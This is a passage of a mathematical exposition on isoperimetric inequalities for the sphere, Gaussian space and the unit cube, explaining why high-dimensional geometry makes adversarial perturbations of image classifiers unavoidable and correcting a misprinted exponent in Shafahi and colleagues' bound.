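# Isoperimetric bounds on the unit cube and unit ball, and what they imply for adversarial perturbations

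## Neighbourhoods of decision regions and the concentration function

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong label. To a person, the altered image often looks the same as the original. Two groups of researchers demonstrated such perturbations in 2013. Defences followed, but new attacks quickly broke most of them, according to *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). These failures raised the question of whether a robust classifier can exist.

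One approach to the question ignores how the classifier works and studies the space in which its inputs lie. In a high-dimensional cube or ball, almost every point lies close to any set that fills at least half the volume. This implies that if a classifier divides the cube or ball into a few regions, none of them negligible in volume, then most points lie close to another region, as *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) notes in its summary of the literature. Isoperimetric inequalities give lower bounds on the size of the boundary or neighbourhood of any set of a given volume, and these bounds quantify how close another region is and for how many points. These results concern points spread over the whole cube or ball. Photographs are not spread out this way, and whether the theorems apply to them depends on how thinly each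 class of photographs covers the space.

### Images as points, classifiers as partitions

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, the image is a point of the unit cube [0,1]^n with n = 784. A colour image has three values per pixel, so 224 × 224 pixels give n = 150,528. Every point of the cube is an image, although nearly all look like static. The unit ball, the set of points at distance at most 1 from a centre, is a less natural way to represent images, but the same phenomenon occurs there on a different scale.

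A classifier gives each point of the cube exactly one label. The set of points with a given label is that label's decision region, so the regions partition the cube. Shafahi and colleagues require only that each region be measurable, meaning that it has a well-defined volume. They ignore any confidence score attached to the label, as well as the training data and the architecture.

Perturbing an image moves it from a point x of the cube to another point x′. The size of the perturbation depends on the choice of distance. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute change, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of coordinates that changed. Brightening 100 greyscale pixels by 0.1 each gives a perturbation of size 1 in ℓ2, 10 in ℓ1, 0.1 in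 ℓ∞ and 100 in ℓ0. "Distance" without a qualifier means ℓ2 distance.

The uniform measure μ(A) of a set A is its share of the total volume, or the probability that a uniformly random point falls in A. The half of the cube where the first coordinate is at most 1/2 has measure 1/2. The corner box where every coordinate is at most 1/2 has measure 2^(−n), which is practically zero for any real image size.

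### How fast a set grows

The ε-neighbourhood of a set A, written A_ε, is the set of points of the space within distance ε of A. If A is the half of the unit cube where the first coordinate is at most 1/2, then for ε up to 1/2, A_ε is the part where that coordinate is at most 1/2 + ε, and its measure is 1/2 + ε.

Other halves of the cube grow differently. One example is the half where the coordinates sum to at most n/2, which is bounded by a cut through the centre perpendicular to the long diagonal. The sum of n independent random coordinates is close to normally distributed, so the measure of this half's neighbourhood involves the function Φ, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. Each coordinate has variance 1/12, which gives the ε-neighbourhood a measure of about Φ(3.46ε). About 96% of the cube therefore lies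 within distance 0.5 of this half, and about 99.97% lies within distance 1. This estimate does not depend on the number of pixels n, although the diameter of the cube is √n.

The concentration function records the worst case over all sets that fill at least half the space:

α(ε) = sup { 1 − μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 }.

The concentration function α(ε) is the largest measure that can remain outside the ε-neighbourhood of a set A of measure at least 1/2. It never exceeds 1/2, since A itself covers that much. In one dimension the worst set is a half-interval at one end, and α(ε) = 1/2 − ε. The half-cube from the previous example shows that α(ε) is at least 1/2 − ε in every dimension, so no bound that holds for all such sets can be much below 1/2 when ε is far smaller than 1/2. In high dimension, α stays small for all larger ε, even though the cube's opposite corners are very far apart. *The Concentration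 of Measure Phenomenon* (Ledoux, 2001), the standard monograph, uses the term normal concentration when α(ε) is at most C·e^(−cε²) for some positive constants C and c. The cube and the ball both have it, with c independent of n for the cube and proportional to n for the ball.

### Why one half

The condition μ(A) ≥ 1/2 fits classifiers well. The decision regions are disjoint and their measures add up to 1, so at most one of them can exceed 1/2. For any other region R, the complement, where the classifier gives a different label, has measure at least 1/2, so the ε-neighbourhood of the complement covers all but at most α(ε) of the space. A point of R outside that neighbourhood is safe, meaning that no step of length ε from it reaches a different label. The safe points of R therefore have total measure at most α(ε), whatever the shape of R. For a classifier with the 1,000 labels of ImageNet,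 a large collection of labelled photographs, this bound applies to at least 999 regions.

The bound α(ε) is a fraction of the whole space, so it is uninformative when R's volume is smaller than α(ε). If R fills a thousandth of the cube and α(ε) is 0.006, the bound doesn't rule out that all of R is safe. The full isoperimetric inequality solves this by using the complement's actual volume, rather than only the fact that it fills at least half the space.

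Sets of measure less than 1/2 also have large neighbourhoods, but at a greater distance. This is a lemma of Ledoux. Suppose μ(A) is greater than α(ε₀). Then the neighbourhood A_ε₀ fills at least half the space. Otherwise, the set B of points outside A_ε₀ would have measure more than 1/2, and the ε₀-neighbourhood of B would miss at most α(ε₀) of the space. Since μ(A) is greater than α(ε₀), some point of A would lie within ε₀ of B, which is a contradiction because every point of B is farther than ε₀ from A. Once A_ε₀ fills half the space, extending it by a further distance ε covers all but at most α(ε). Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, apply this two-step argument to the set where a classifier makes mistakes, which may fill only 1% of the space.

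### Far from each other, close to every large set

It seems strange that a random point in high dimension should be close to every large set when it is far from nearly every other point. The distance between two random points of the cube typically grows like √n, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart.

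The diagonal half-cube shows how both can hold. When n = 784, the brightness values of a random image in the brighter half typically add up to about 8 more than n/2. A random image from the darker half is about 11 away, because the two differ substantially in almost every pixel. But darkening every pixel by about 0.01 is enough to enter the darker half, and that step has length about 0.29. The distance to a set is the distance to its nearest point, which can be much closer than a random point when the set fills half the cube.

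For sets with no such simple description, the argument is more abstract and uses the distance F(x) from x to A. This function is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that moving x by some distance changes F by at most that distance. Ledoux, crediting Michel Talagrand, gives the general principle that a quantity depending smoothly on many independent variables, and not too much on any one of them, is essentially constant. Here the variables are the n coordinates. Since F is 0 on A, and A fills at least half the space, 0 is a median of F. F stays near its median on nearly all of the space, so nearly every point is close to A. (Ledoux also singles out the value 1/2 because of this link to medians.) The same thing happens in Gaussian space, where the coordinates are independent standard normal variables. Although that space is unbounded, almost every point lies within 5 or 10 of any given set of measure one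 half.

Even with these bounds, a very small set can be far from most points. For example, a random point of the 784-dimensional cube is typically between 5 and 6 away from the corner box of measure 2^(−784).

### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

So far we have counted a perturbation as successful if it moves a point into a region with a different label, but not all papers on the subject use that criterion. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions they found by what each one compares with the classifier's label for the perturbed point. Let h(x) be the classifier's label and c(x) the true label.

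| Name | Condition on the perturbed point x′ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The classifier changes its answer |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The classifier is wrong about the new point |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The new answer differs from the original point's true label |

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions are equivalent if the classifier was right about the original point. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent if the perturbation is too small to change the true label. When both conditions hold, all three definitions coincide. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that the definitions nearly coincide in practice when the classifier is accurate and the perturbations are small.

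It can fail badly elsewhere. A perfect classifier has an empty error region, so it has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition. But it still has decision boundaries, and under the other two definitions every point near a boundary has an adversarial example, even where the true label changes across that boundary.

Diochnos and colleagues also analysed an imperfect classifier whose inputs are random strings of bits. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when three particular bits are all 1, while the classifier answers 1 only when those three and 47 others are all 1. On average, about 25 of the classifier's 50 bits are 0, and all of them have to flip before its answer changes, so it looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. Making it wrong usually requires only setting the three relevant bits to 1, which takes one or two flips on average. The true label is then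 1, but the classifier still answers 0. The average perturbation therefore differs by more than a factor of ten between the two definitions.

The set that has to grow also depends on the definition. Under prediction change, it is the complement of a decision region, which usually fills more than half the space already. Under the error-region definition, it is the error region, which is small in a good classifier, so the two-stage argument is needed. Shafahi and colleagues compare the new label with the class the original point came from, so theirs is a corrupted-instance definition, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues classify it as prediction change. The difference does not matter here, because the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues counts points that the classifier already gets wrong as a separate outcome.

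### From Lévy's sphere to classifiers

The mathematics is much older than its application to adversarial perturbations. Ledoux's lecture slides, *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, begin the history in 1914 with Émile Borel, who stated the law of large numbers geometrically: most of a high-dimensional cube lies close, relative to the cube's width, to the central plane perpendicular to its diagonal. The slides date Paul Lévy's inequality for the sphere to 1919. It states that a continuous function that varies little over short distances is nearly constant on almost all of a high-dimensional sphere.

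Lévy's inequality rests on the isoperimetric fact that, among all sets of a given measure on the sphere, a round cap has the smallest neighbourhood. Lehec (2025) attributes this fact to Lévy around 1950, but Ledoux's slides credit Erhard Schmidt in 1948.

In the early 1970s Vitali Milman used Lévy's inequality to give a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem, which states that every high-dimensional convex body has slices of fairly high dimension that are almost ellipsoids. Milman chose the slice at random. Concentration makes the body's norm nearly constant on the sphere, so most slices are nearly round. Dan Amir and Milman later introduced the concentration function, and Mikhail Gromov and Milman formalised it.

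The papers that applied these ideas to classifiers appeared within a year. In *Adversarial Spheres* (January 2018), Justin Gilmer, Luke Metz and colleagues studied the artificial task of telling two concentric spheres apart, and linked the existence of nearby errors to a small overall error rate. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (February 2018), Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi considered images that a smooth generative model produces from Gaussian noise. Shafahi and colleagues then studied the cube, Diochnos and colleagues studied strings of random bits, and Mahloujifar and colleagues studied any space with a small concentration function, including the cube and ball. By 2026 the argument had appeared in books on deep learning theory. One of them, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), presents the sphere theorem as a useful abstraction that probably does not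 explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

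## The isoperimetric inequalities for the sphere and for Gaussian space

It is usually very hard to find which set of a given measure has the smallest neighbourhood. According to Yu (2025), in *Large Deviations Principle for Isoperimetry and Its Equivalence to Nonlinear Log-Sobolev Inequalities*, mathematicians know the exact isoperimetric profile of only a few spaces, including the sphere and Gaussian space. The bounds for the unit ball and the unit cube follow from these two cases by mapping one space onto another.

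### Caps on the sphere

The unit sphere S^(n−1) is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in n-dimensional space. The superscript is n−1 because the surface has one dimension fewer than the space around it. Distance on the sphere usually means geodesic distance, the length of the shortest arc between two points, which equals the angle between them in radians. For a subset A of the sphere, μ(A) is the fraction of the surface area that A covers. A cap is the set of points on the sphere within a given angle of some centre, and a cap of angle π/2 is a half-sphere.

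The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere says that if C is a cap with the same measure as A, then

μ(A_ε) ≥ μ(C_ε) for every ε > 0.

An arc is never shorter than the straight line between its ends, so any point within geodesic distance ε of A is also within Euclidean distance ε. Lower bounds on geodesic neighbourhoods therefore hold for ℓ2 neighbourhoods too.

### Two-point symmetrisation

One proof changes A step by step into a cap without enlarging its neighbourhoods. *Concentration, results and applications* (Schechtman, 1999) sketches this proof and credits the method to Baernstein and Taylor. *Stability of the isodiametric problem on the sphere* (2022) traces the operation performed at each step to Wolontis, and its use in proving this theorem to Benyamini.

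A hyperplane through the centre of the sphere divides it into two halves, which we call upper and lower, and reflection in the hyperplane swaps them. We form A\* from A by replacing each lower point whose reflection is not in A with that reflection, and keeping all other points of A. Reflection preserves area, so A\* has the same measure as A.

The ε-neighbourhood of A\* is no larger than that of A, because two points on the same side of the mirror are at least as close to each other as either is to the other's reflection.

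- If y and z are both upper points, A contains y or its image, so A_ε contains z or its image. Symmetrising A_ε then puts z in the set.
- If y is upper and z is lower, the image of z is at least as close to y as z is. A_ε therefore contains both z and its image, and symmetrising leaves both in place.
- If y is lower, A must contain both y and its image, so A_ε again contains both z and its image.

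In every case z belongs to (A_ε)\*, which has the same measure as A_ε. Hence μ((A\*)_ε) ≤ μ(A_ε).

On a circle, a single reflection can be enough to turn a set into a half-circle. Let A consist of two opposite quarter-circles, from −45° to 45° and from 135° to 225°. Its measure is 1/2, and its neighbourhood extends beyond four endpoints. The first quarter lies on the upper side of the line through 135° and 315°, so it stays in place. The second is reflected across that line to the empty arc from 45° to 135°, and the two join into a half-circle with only two endpoints. For ε = 0.1, the measure of the neighbourhood falls from about 0.564 to 0.532.

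One reflection doesn't generally produce a cap, so the proof uses a compactness argument. Fix a cap C with the same measure as A. Among all closed sets that have this measure and whose ε-neighbourhoods are no larger than A's for any ε, let B be one that overlaps C as much as possible. Such a B exists by compactness. Suppose B differs from C by more than a set of measure zero. Then there is a point x outside C near which B fills almost everything, and a point y inside C near which B is almost absent. Place the mirror halfway between x and y, with y on the upper side. Symmetrising moves most of the part of B near x to the neighbourhood of y, and moves no part of B out of C. The new set therefore overlaps C more than B does, which contradicts the choice of B. So B equals C up to a set of measure zero, and C's neighbourhoods are no larger than A's.

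### The half-sphere estimate

The theorem reduces every set of measure 1/2 to one calculation, the measure that remains outside the ε-neighbourhood of a half-sphere H. The points at angle θ beyond the edge of H form a smaller sphere of radius cos θ and dimension n − 2, so their total size is proportional to cos^(n−2) θ. Therefore

1 − μ(H_ε) = ∫_ε^(π/2) cos^(n−2) θ dθ ÷ (2 ∫_0^(π/2) cos^(n−2) θ dθ).

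For the upper integral, use the inequality cos θ ≤ e^(−θ²/2). Writing θ = ε + s gives θ² ≥ ε² + s², so the integral is at most e^(−(n−2)ε²/2) times the integral of e^(−(n−2)s²/2) over all positive s, which equals √(π/(2(n−2))). The integral in the denominator is a classical one, named after John Wallis, and it is at least √(π/(2(n−1))). Together these give

1 − μ(H_ε) ≤ ½ √((n−1)/(n−2)) · e^(−(n−2)ε²/2).

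From n = 4 onwards the factor in front of the exponential is below √(π/8) ≈ 0.627, the constant that most authors print.

The sources print different exponents, however, partly because they index the sphere's dimension differently. The usual reference is a 1986 book by Milman and Schechtman. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024) point out in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* that the book states the bound for S^(n+1). That sphere lies in a space of dimension n + 2, so the n in the book's exponent is two less than the dimension of the surrounding space. Talagrand's *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities* uses different indexing but agrees with the book. The table converts each version so that n is always the dimension of the surrounding space.

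| Source | Sphere as written | Exponent as written | Exponent when the sphere lies in n dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milman and Schechtman | S^(n+1) | −nε²/2 | −(n−2)ε²/2 |
| *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities* | S_N in N + 1 dimensions | −(N−1)ε²/2 | −(n−2)ε²/2 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | S^(n−1) | −(n−1)ε²/2 | −(n−1)ε²/2 |
| Schechtman | S^(n−1) | −nε²/2 | −nε²/2 |
| Aubrun and colleagues | S^(n−1) | −nε²/2 | −nε²/2 |

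Shafahi and colleagues cite the 1986 book for an exponent slightly stronger than the one it contains. Their bound is nevertheless true, and so is Schechtman's, because Aubrun and colleagues proved a better one. For n > 2 and μ(A) ≥ 1/2,

μ(A_ε) ≥ 1 − ½ e^(−nε²/2).

The proof compares the exact measure outside H_ε with ½e^(−nε²/2). For each fixed ε, the ratio of the first to the second never rises when n increases by 2, so checking n = 3 and n = 4 establishes the inequality for all n ≥ 3. On the circle, where n = 2, the inequality fails narrowly for ε between about 1.06 and 1.19. It holds there if the constant ½ is replaced by √(π/8), so 1 − √(π/8)·e^(−nε²/2) is a valid lower bound on the measure of H_ε for every n ≥ 2.

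The choice of exponent hardly matters for images. With n = 784 and ε = 0.1, replacing n by n − 2 changes the exponential by 1%. Using the simple form of the bound loses more accuracy. It allows up to 1.0% of the sphere to lie outside the neighbourhood, while the true figure for a half-sphere is about 0.26%. Aubrun and colleagues quote a sharper but less convenient estimate, which replaces the exponential with cos^(n−1) ε and has a factor of about 1/(ε√(2πn)) in front. This estimate gives 0.28%.

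### Half-spaces in Gaussian space

On the unit sphere, the distance needed to reach nearly every point shrinks like 1/√n. If the sphere has radius √n instead, all distances grow by a factor of √n, and the bound for a distance r becomes 1 − ½e^(−r²/2), which does not depend on n. Distances in Gaussian space are on the same scale as on this larger sphere.

The standard Gaussian measure γ on n-dimensional space is the distribution of n independent standard normal coordinates. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut, such as the set where x₁ < a, which has measure Φ(a). Its ε-neighbourhood is the set where x₁ < a + ε, with measure Φ(a + ε). The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality says that no set of the same measure grows more slowly:

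if γ(A) = Φ(a), then γ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε).

For a set of measure 1/2, a is 0, so at most 1 − Φ(ε) of the space lies farther than ε from it, which is 2.3% at ε = 2 and 0.13% at ε = 3. For a set of measure 1%, a ≈ −2.33, so the points within 4.65 of it make up at least 99% of the space. These bounds do not depend on the dimension n. *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012) contrasts this with ordinary volume in unbounded space, where balls are the extremal sets and the isoperimetric profile changes with n.

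### A limit of high-dimensional spheres

Sudakov and Tsirelson, and independently Borell, proved the theorem in the 1970s. According to O'Donnell's *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014), both proofs start from Lévy's inequality for the sphere and use a limit named after Henri Poincaré. If a point is chosen uniformly at random from the sphere of radius √N in N dimensions, the distribution of its first n coordinates approaches the standard Gaussian measure as N grows with n fixed.

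Let A be a set in n-dimensional space with γ(A) = Φ(a), and let B be the set of points on the large sphere whose first n coordinates form a point of A. For large N, B has measure close to Φ(a). Dropping coordinates never increases a distance, so if a point of the sphere is within ε of B, its first n coordinates are within ε of A. Therefore, in the limit, γ(A_ε) is at least the measure of B_ε.

By the spherical theorem, B_ε has at least the measure of the ε-neighbourhood of a cap with the same measure as B. This cap is the set where x₁ is below a threshold close to a. On a sphere of radius √N, moving a point near the equator a distance ε in the direction of increasing x₁ turns it by an angle of ε/√N and raises x₁ by almost exactly ε. The neighbourhood of the cap is therefore close to the set where x₁ < a + ε, which has measure close to Φ(a + ε). The approximations become exact as N tends to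 infinity.

Ehrhard later found a symmetrisation that works directly in Gaussian space. It also led Ehrhard to a stronger inequality, which Latała, in *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, states as

Φ⁻¹(γ(λA + (1−λ)B)) ≥ λΦ⁻¹(γ(A)) + (1−λ)Φ⁻¹(γ(B)),

where λA + (1−λ)B is the set of weighted averages of a point of A and a point of B, λ is between 0 and 1, and at least one of the sets is convex. To recover the isoperimetric inequality, replace A by A/λ and let B be a ball of radius ε/(1−λ). The set of averages is then A_ε, and as λ approaches 1 the right-hand side approaches Φ⁻¹(γ(A)) + ε.

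### Bobkov's inequality

A quite different proof begins with a single coin toss. Bobkov (1997), in *An Isoperimetric Inequality on the Discrete Cube*, works with boundaries rather than neighbourhoods. The Gaussian boundary measure γ⁺(A) is the rate at which the neighbourhood starts to grow, the lower limit of (γ(A_h) − γ(A))/h as h shrinks to 0. For the half-space x₁ < a it equals φ(a), where φ is the standard normal density. A half-space of measure p therefore has boundary measure

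I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

The function I(p) is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and reaches its maximum of about 0.399 at p = 1/2. The aim is to show that γ⁺(A) ≥ I(γ(A)) for every set A.

Bobkov proves a more general inequality about functions. For every smooth function f with values between 0 and 1, with E denoting the average over Gaussian space and |∇f| the length of the gradient,

I(E f) ≤ E √(I(f)² + |∇f|²).

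**Two points.** Replace Gaussian space by the two points −1 and 1, each with probability 1/2, and let f take the values a and b there. The gradient becomes half the difference between the values, and the inequality reads

I((a+b)/2) ≤ ½ √(I(a)² + ((a−b)/2)²) + ½ √(I(b)² + ((a−b)/2)²).

The function I satisfies I·I″ = −1, and O'Donnell explains how this relates to the two-point inequality. If a = c + δ and b = c − δ with δ small, the left-hand side of the inequality is I(c), and the right-hand side is I(c) + (I(c)·I″(c) + 1)δ²/(2I(c)), plus terms of order δ⁴. The δ² term vanishes because I·I″ = −1, so the two sides differ only by terms of order δ⁴. Bobkov shows that I is the largest continuous function that is zero at both ends of its domain and satisfies the two-point inequality.

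For larger gaps, Bobkov squares the inequality twice to remove the roots, then uses the convexity of the square of I′. O'Donnell gives an alternative proof, based on an idea of Barthe and Maurey, that requires only the small-gap case. A random walk starts at 0 and takes steps of ±δ until it reaches −1 or 1, with equal probability. Applying the inequality at each step introduces an error much smaller than δ², and the walk takes 1/δ² steps on average, so the total error goes to 0 as δ shrinks.

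**Products.** The next space is the set of strings of n signs, each −1 or 1. The squared gradient of f at a string is the sum, over the n positions, of the squared half-difference in f when that sign flips. Bobkov extends the inequality from n signs to n + 1 by fixing the last sign, which splits f into two functions f₀ and f₁ of n signs, with averages a₀ and a₁. The inequality already holds for f₀ and f₁ separately. The triangle inequality for vectors, E √(u² + v²) ≥ √((E u)² + (E v)²), combines it with the half-difference between f₀ and f₁. The remaining step is the two-point inequality for a₀ and a₁.

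The Gaussian inequality follows from the discrete inequality for k signs. For a smooth function f of one real variable, we apply the discrete inequality to f((x₁ + … + x_k)/√k) and let k grow. The argument of f approaches a standard normal variable by the central limit theorem. Flipping one sign moves the argument by 2/√k, so each half-difference is about f′/√k in size, and the k squares add up to about f′². In the limit, this gives the Gaussian inequality for one variable. For n variables, the same proof uses n separate blocks of signs.

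To pass from functions to a set A, let f equal 1 on A and fall linearly to 0 over a distance h outside it. Since √(x² + y²) ≤ x + y for non-negative x and y, I(E f) is at most E I(f) + E |∇f|. I(f) is zero except on the thin shell around A where f is strictly between 0 and 1, so E I(f) tends to 0 with h if the measure of the shell does. If the shell keeps a positive measure as h shrinks, the boundary measure is infinite and the inequality holds trivially. The gradient has length 1/h on the shell, so E |∇f| is at most (γ(A_h) − γ(A))/h. Letting h tend to 0 gives I(γ(A)) ≤ γ⁺(A).

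The inequality for strings of signs is not tight for sets of strings, although it gives the exact Gaussian bound in the limit. For a set of half the strings, its lower bound on the boundary is 0.399. The set of strings whose first sign is 1 has a boundary of 0.5, and the set with a majority of 1s has a boundary of about 0.564, which is √2 times the lower bound. Deriving the Gaussian bound avoids this loss by applying the inequality to smooth functions of many signs and passing to sets only after taking the limit.

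Several other proofs of Bobkov's inequality have since appeared. Bakry and Ledoux smoothed f with the heat flow and showed that the right-hand side changes monotonically. Barthe and Ivanisvili (2017), in *Bobkov's Inequality via Optimal Control Theory*, gave a short proof by dynamic programming. Koirala (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian Isoperimetry along a Ricci Flow*, extended the heat-flow argument to curved spaces whose geometry changes over time.

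### From boundary to neighbourhood

Bobkov's result concerns only the first instant of growth, whereas an adversarial perturbation has a definite size. Koirala gives the step between them in a few lines. Let v(ε) be the measure of A_ε. Its rate of growth is at least the boundary measure of A_ε, and the boundary inequality applies to A_ε just as it does to A. So for almost every ε,

v′(ε) ≥ φ(Φ⁻¹(v(ε))).

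The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at v is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(v)). By the chain rule,

d/dε Φ⁻¹(v(ε)) = v′(ε)/φ(Φ⁻¹(v(ε))) ≥ 1.

The quantity Φ⁻¹(v) therefore grows at a rate of at least 1. If γ(A) = Φ(a), it starts at a, so after a distance ε it is at least a + ε, and v(ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε). The measure v may jump, but only upwards, so the inequality still holds.

The guaranteed growth rate of a neighbourhood's measure varies with how much of the space it already fills. A set of measure 1% has a boundary measure of at least 0.027, so its measure initially grows by at least 0.027 per unit of distance, which is 2.7 times the set's own measure. The guaranteed rate rises to 0.399 when the neighbourhood fills half the space, then falls to 0.054 at a measure of 97.7%. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the guaranteed measure and plotting it against distance gives a straight line of slope 1.

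The same calculation works in other spaces. If every set of measure p has a boundary of at least c·I(p), then Φ⁻¹ of the ε-neighbourhood's measure grows with ε at a rate of at least c, so a set of measure Φ(a) has an ε-neighbourhood of measure at least Φ(a + cε). *An explicit dimension-free isoperimetric plateau in the cube* (Yu, 2026) derives c = √(2π) for the unit cube by applying Φ to each Gaussian coordinate.

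Adding distances on the Φ⁻¹ scale also shows that the two-step argument for small sets is loose in Gaussian space only because it uses a simplified tail bound. With the exact concentration function, 1 − Φ(ε), expanding a set of measure 1% to 50% takes a distance of 2.33, and expanding it from there to 99% takes another 2.33. The total of 4.65 matches the full isoperimetric inequality. With the simpler bound ½e^(−ε²/2), each step takes 2.80 and the total is 5.59.

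## The bound for the unit cube, its proof and how sharp it is

On the sphere and in Gaussian space, a single family of sets has the smallest ε-neighbourhoods for every volume and every ε. The cube has no such family, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that the set with the smallest ε-neighbourhood there, if one exists, depends on both its volume and ε. The Gaussian inequality still gives a lower bound on the size of ε-neighbourhoods in the cube, because a simple map takes Gaussian space onto the cube and shortens every distance.

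### The theorem

Let A be a measurable subset of [0,1]^n, and choose a so that vol(A) = Φ(a). Then for every ε > 0,

vol(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + √(2π)·ε).

This is the Gaussian inequality with ε multiplied by √(2π) ≈ 2.51. If A fills at least half the cube, then a ≥ 0, and the volume outside A_ε is at most

1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε) ≤ ½·e^(−πε²).

| ε | 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε) | ½·e^(−πε²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.228 |
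| 1 | 0.0061 | 0.0216 |
| 2 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The bound does not depend on the number of pixels n. At least 99.4% of the cube lies within distance 1 of any set that fills half of it. In a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, a step of length 1 changes each pixel by about 0.036 if the change is spread equally.

For a set of volume 1%, the theorem guarantees that the points within 0.93 of it fill at least half the cube, and the points within 1.86 fill at least 99%. Two sets of volume 1% are therefore at most 1.86 apart, because their neighbourhoods of radius 0.93 each fill at least half the cube and so must meet. *Dimension-free estimates on distances between subsets of volume ε* (Ismailov, Kanel-Belov and Ivlev, 2023) proves more generally that, in any dimension, two sets of the same volume v below one half are at most 2|Φ⁻¹(v)|/√(2π) apart.

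### The proof

Let T be the map from Gaussian space to the cube that applies Φ to each coordinate:

T(z₁, …, z_n) = (Φ(z₁), …, Φ(z_n)).

This map turns a Gaussian vector into a uniformly random point in the cube. If Z is a standard normal variable and u lies between 0 and 1, then Φ(Z) ≤ u exactly when Z ≤ Φ⁻¹(u), which happens with probability u. Φ(Z) is therefore uniform on [0,1]. The coordinates of T(z) are independent because each depends on only one coordinate of z. So the volume of any subset S of the cube equals the Gaussian measure of T⁻¹(S), the set of points that T sends into S.

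The map also shrinks distances. The derivative of Φ is the normal density φ, which never exceeds φ(0) = 1/√(2π). Therefore |Φ(z_i) − Φ(w_i)| ≤ |z_i − w_i|/√(2π) in each coordinate. Squaring and adding over the coordinates gives

‖T(z) − T(w)‖ ≤ ‖z − w‖/√(2π),

so T is a Lipschitz map with constant 1/√(2π).

Let A have volume Φ(a), and let B = T⁻¹(A). Then γ(B) = Φ(a), where γ is the Gaussian measure. By the Gaussian inequality, the set of points within √(2π)·ε of B has Gaussian measure at least Φ(a + √(2π)·ε). T maps each of these points to within ε of A, so the volume of A_ε is also at least Φ(a + √(2π)·ε), which proves the theorem.

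Shafahi and colleagues took this method from Ledoux's monograph and tightened the constants. Ismailov and colleagues followed a version by Antonio Ros and rescaled the Gaussian density to e^(−πx²) so that the map has Lipschitz constant 1.

The Lipschitz estimate in the proof becomes less accurate near the faces of the cube. Moving a Gaussian coordinate from 0 to 1 raises a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.84, but moving it from 2 to 3 raises the brightness only from 0.977 to 0.999. The estimate allows for a change of 0.40 in both cases.

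### A misprint in the exponent

The upper tail 1 − Φ(t) has no elementary formula, so Shafahi and colleagues replace it with a simpler expression. A standard estimate for t > 0 is

1 − Φ(t) < e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)).

Substituting t = √(2π)·ε bounds the volume outside A_ε by e^(−πε²)/(2πε). At ε = 1 this bound is 0.0069, close to the exact tail of 0.0061. Below ε ≈ 0.26 the bound exceeds one half, so it is weaker than what already follows from assuming that A fills half the cube.

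Shafahi and colleagues give e^(−2πε²)/(2πε) instead, with twice the exponent. The error is in the last line of their Appendix A, where they use a correct tail estimate for the integral of e^(−t²), but the normal density contains e^(−t²/2). Substituting t = √(2π)·ε into their estimate produces 2πε² where the proof gives πε². The error carries over from the lemma to their main theorem about adversarial examples in the cube.

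The exponent is correct elsewhere in the same paper. The introduction and a later theorem, on whether a class contains any vulnerable point, both use ½·e^(−πε²). A remark after the main theorem also has the correct exponent, but the inequality sign in its tail estimate is reversed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the bound with πε² and explain in a footnote that they are correcting a typo.

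The misprint makes perturbations look more powerful than the proof shows. To leave at most one millionth of the cube outside the neighbourhood, the theorem requires ε ≈ 1.90, but the misprinted formula gives 1.36. For large ε, the ratio of the correct distance to the misprinted one approaches √2.

The misprinted formula does not follow from the proof, but it could still be true, because the theorem may overestimate how much of the cube can lie outside the set's neighbourhood. Refuting the formula requires a set of volume one half whose neighbourhood leaves out more of the cube than the formula allows.

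### Three test sets

The ε-neighbourhood of the half-cube x₁ ≤ 1/2 has volume 1/2 + ε, which grows at a rate of 1 as ε increases. The theorem's lower bound, Φ(√(2π)·ε), also starts at 1/2, and its initial rate is √(2π)·φ(0) = 1. The theorem is therefore almost exact for small ε. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.599 and the actual volume is 0.600. Because the initial rates are equal, the theorem would be false with any constant larger than √(2π).

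The half-cube is a poor test of the bound's sharpness at larger distances, since its neighbourhood is the whole cube once ε reaches 1/2. For large n, the volume of the neighbourhood of the diagonal half-cube, where the coordinates sum to at most n/2, grows at a rate of about √12 ≈ 3.46 on the Φ⁻¹ scale, compared with the guaranteed 2.51.

A third set grows more slowly than the diagonal half-cube. Yu uses it, in the paper of October 2026, to bound the isoperimetric profile of the cube from above. Let

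g(x) = √(2/n)·(cos πx₁ + … + cos πx_n),

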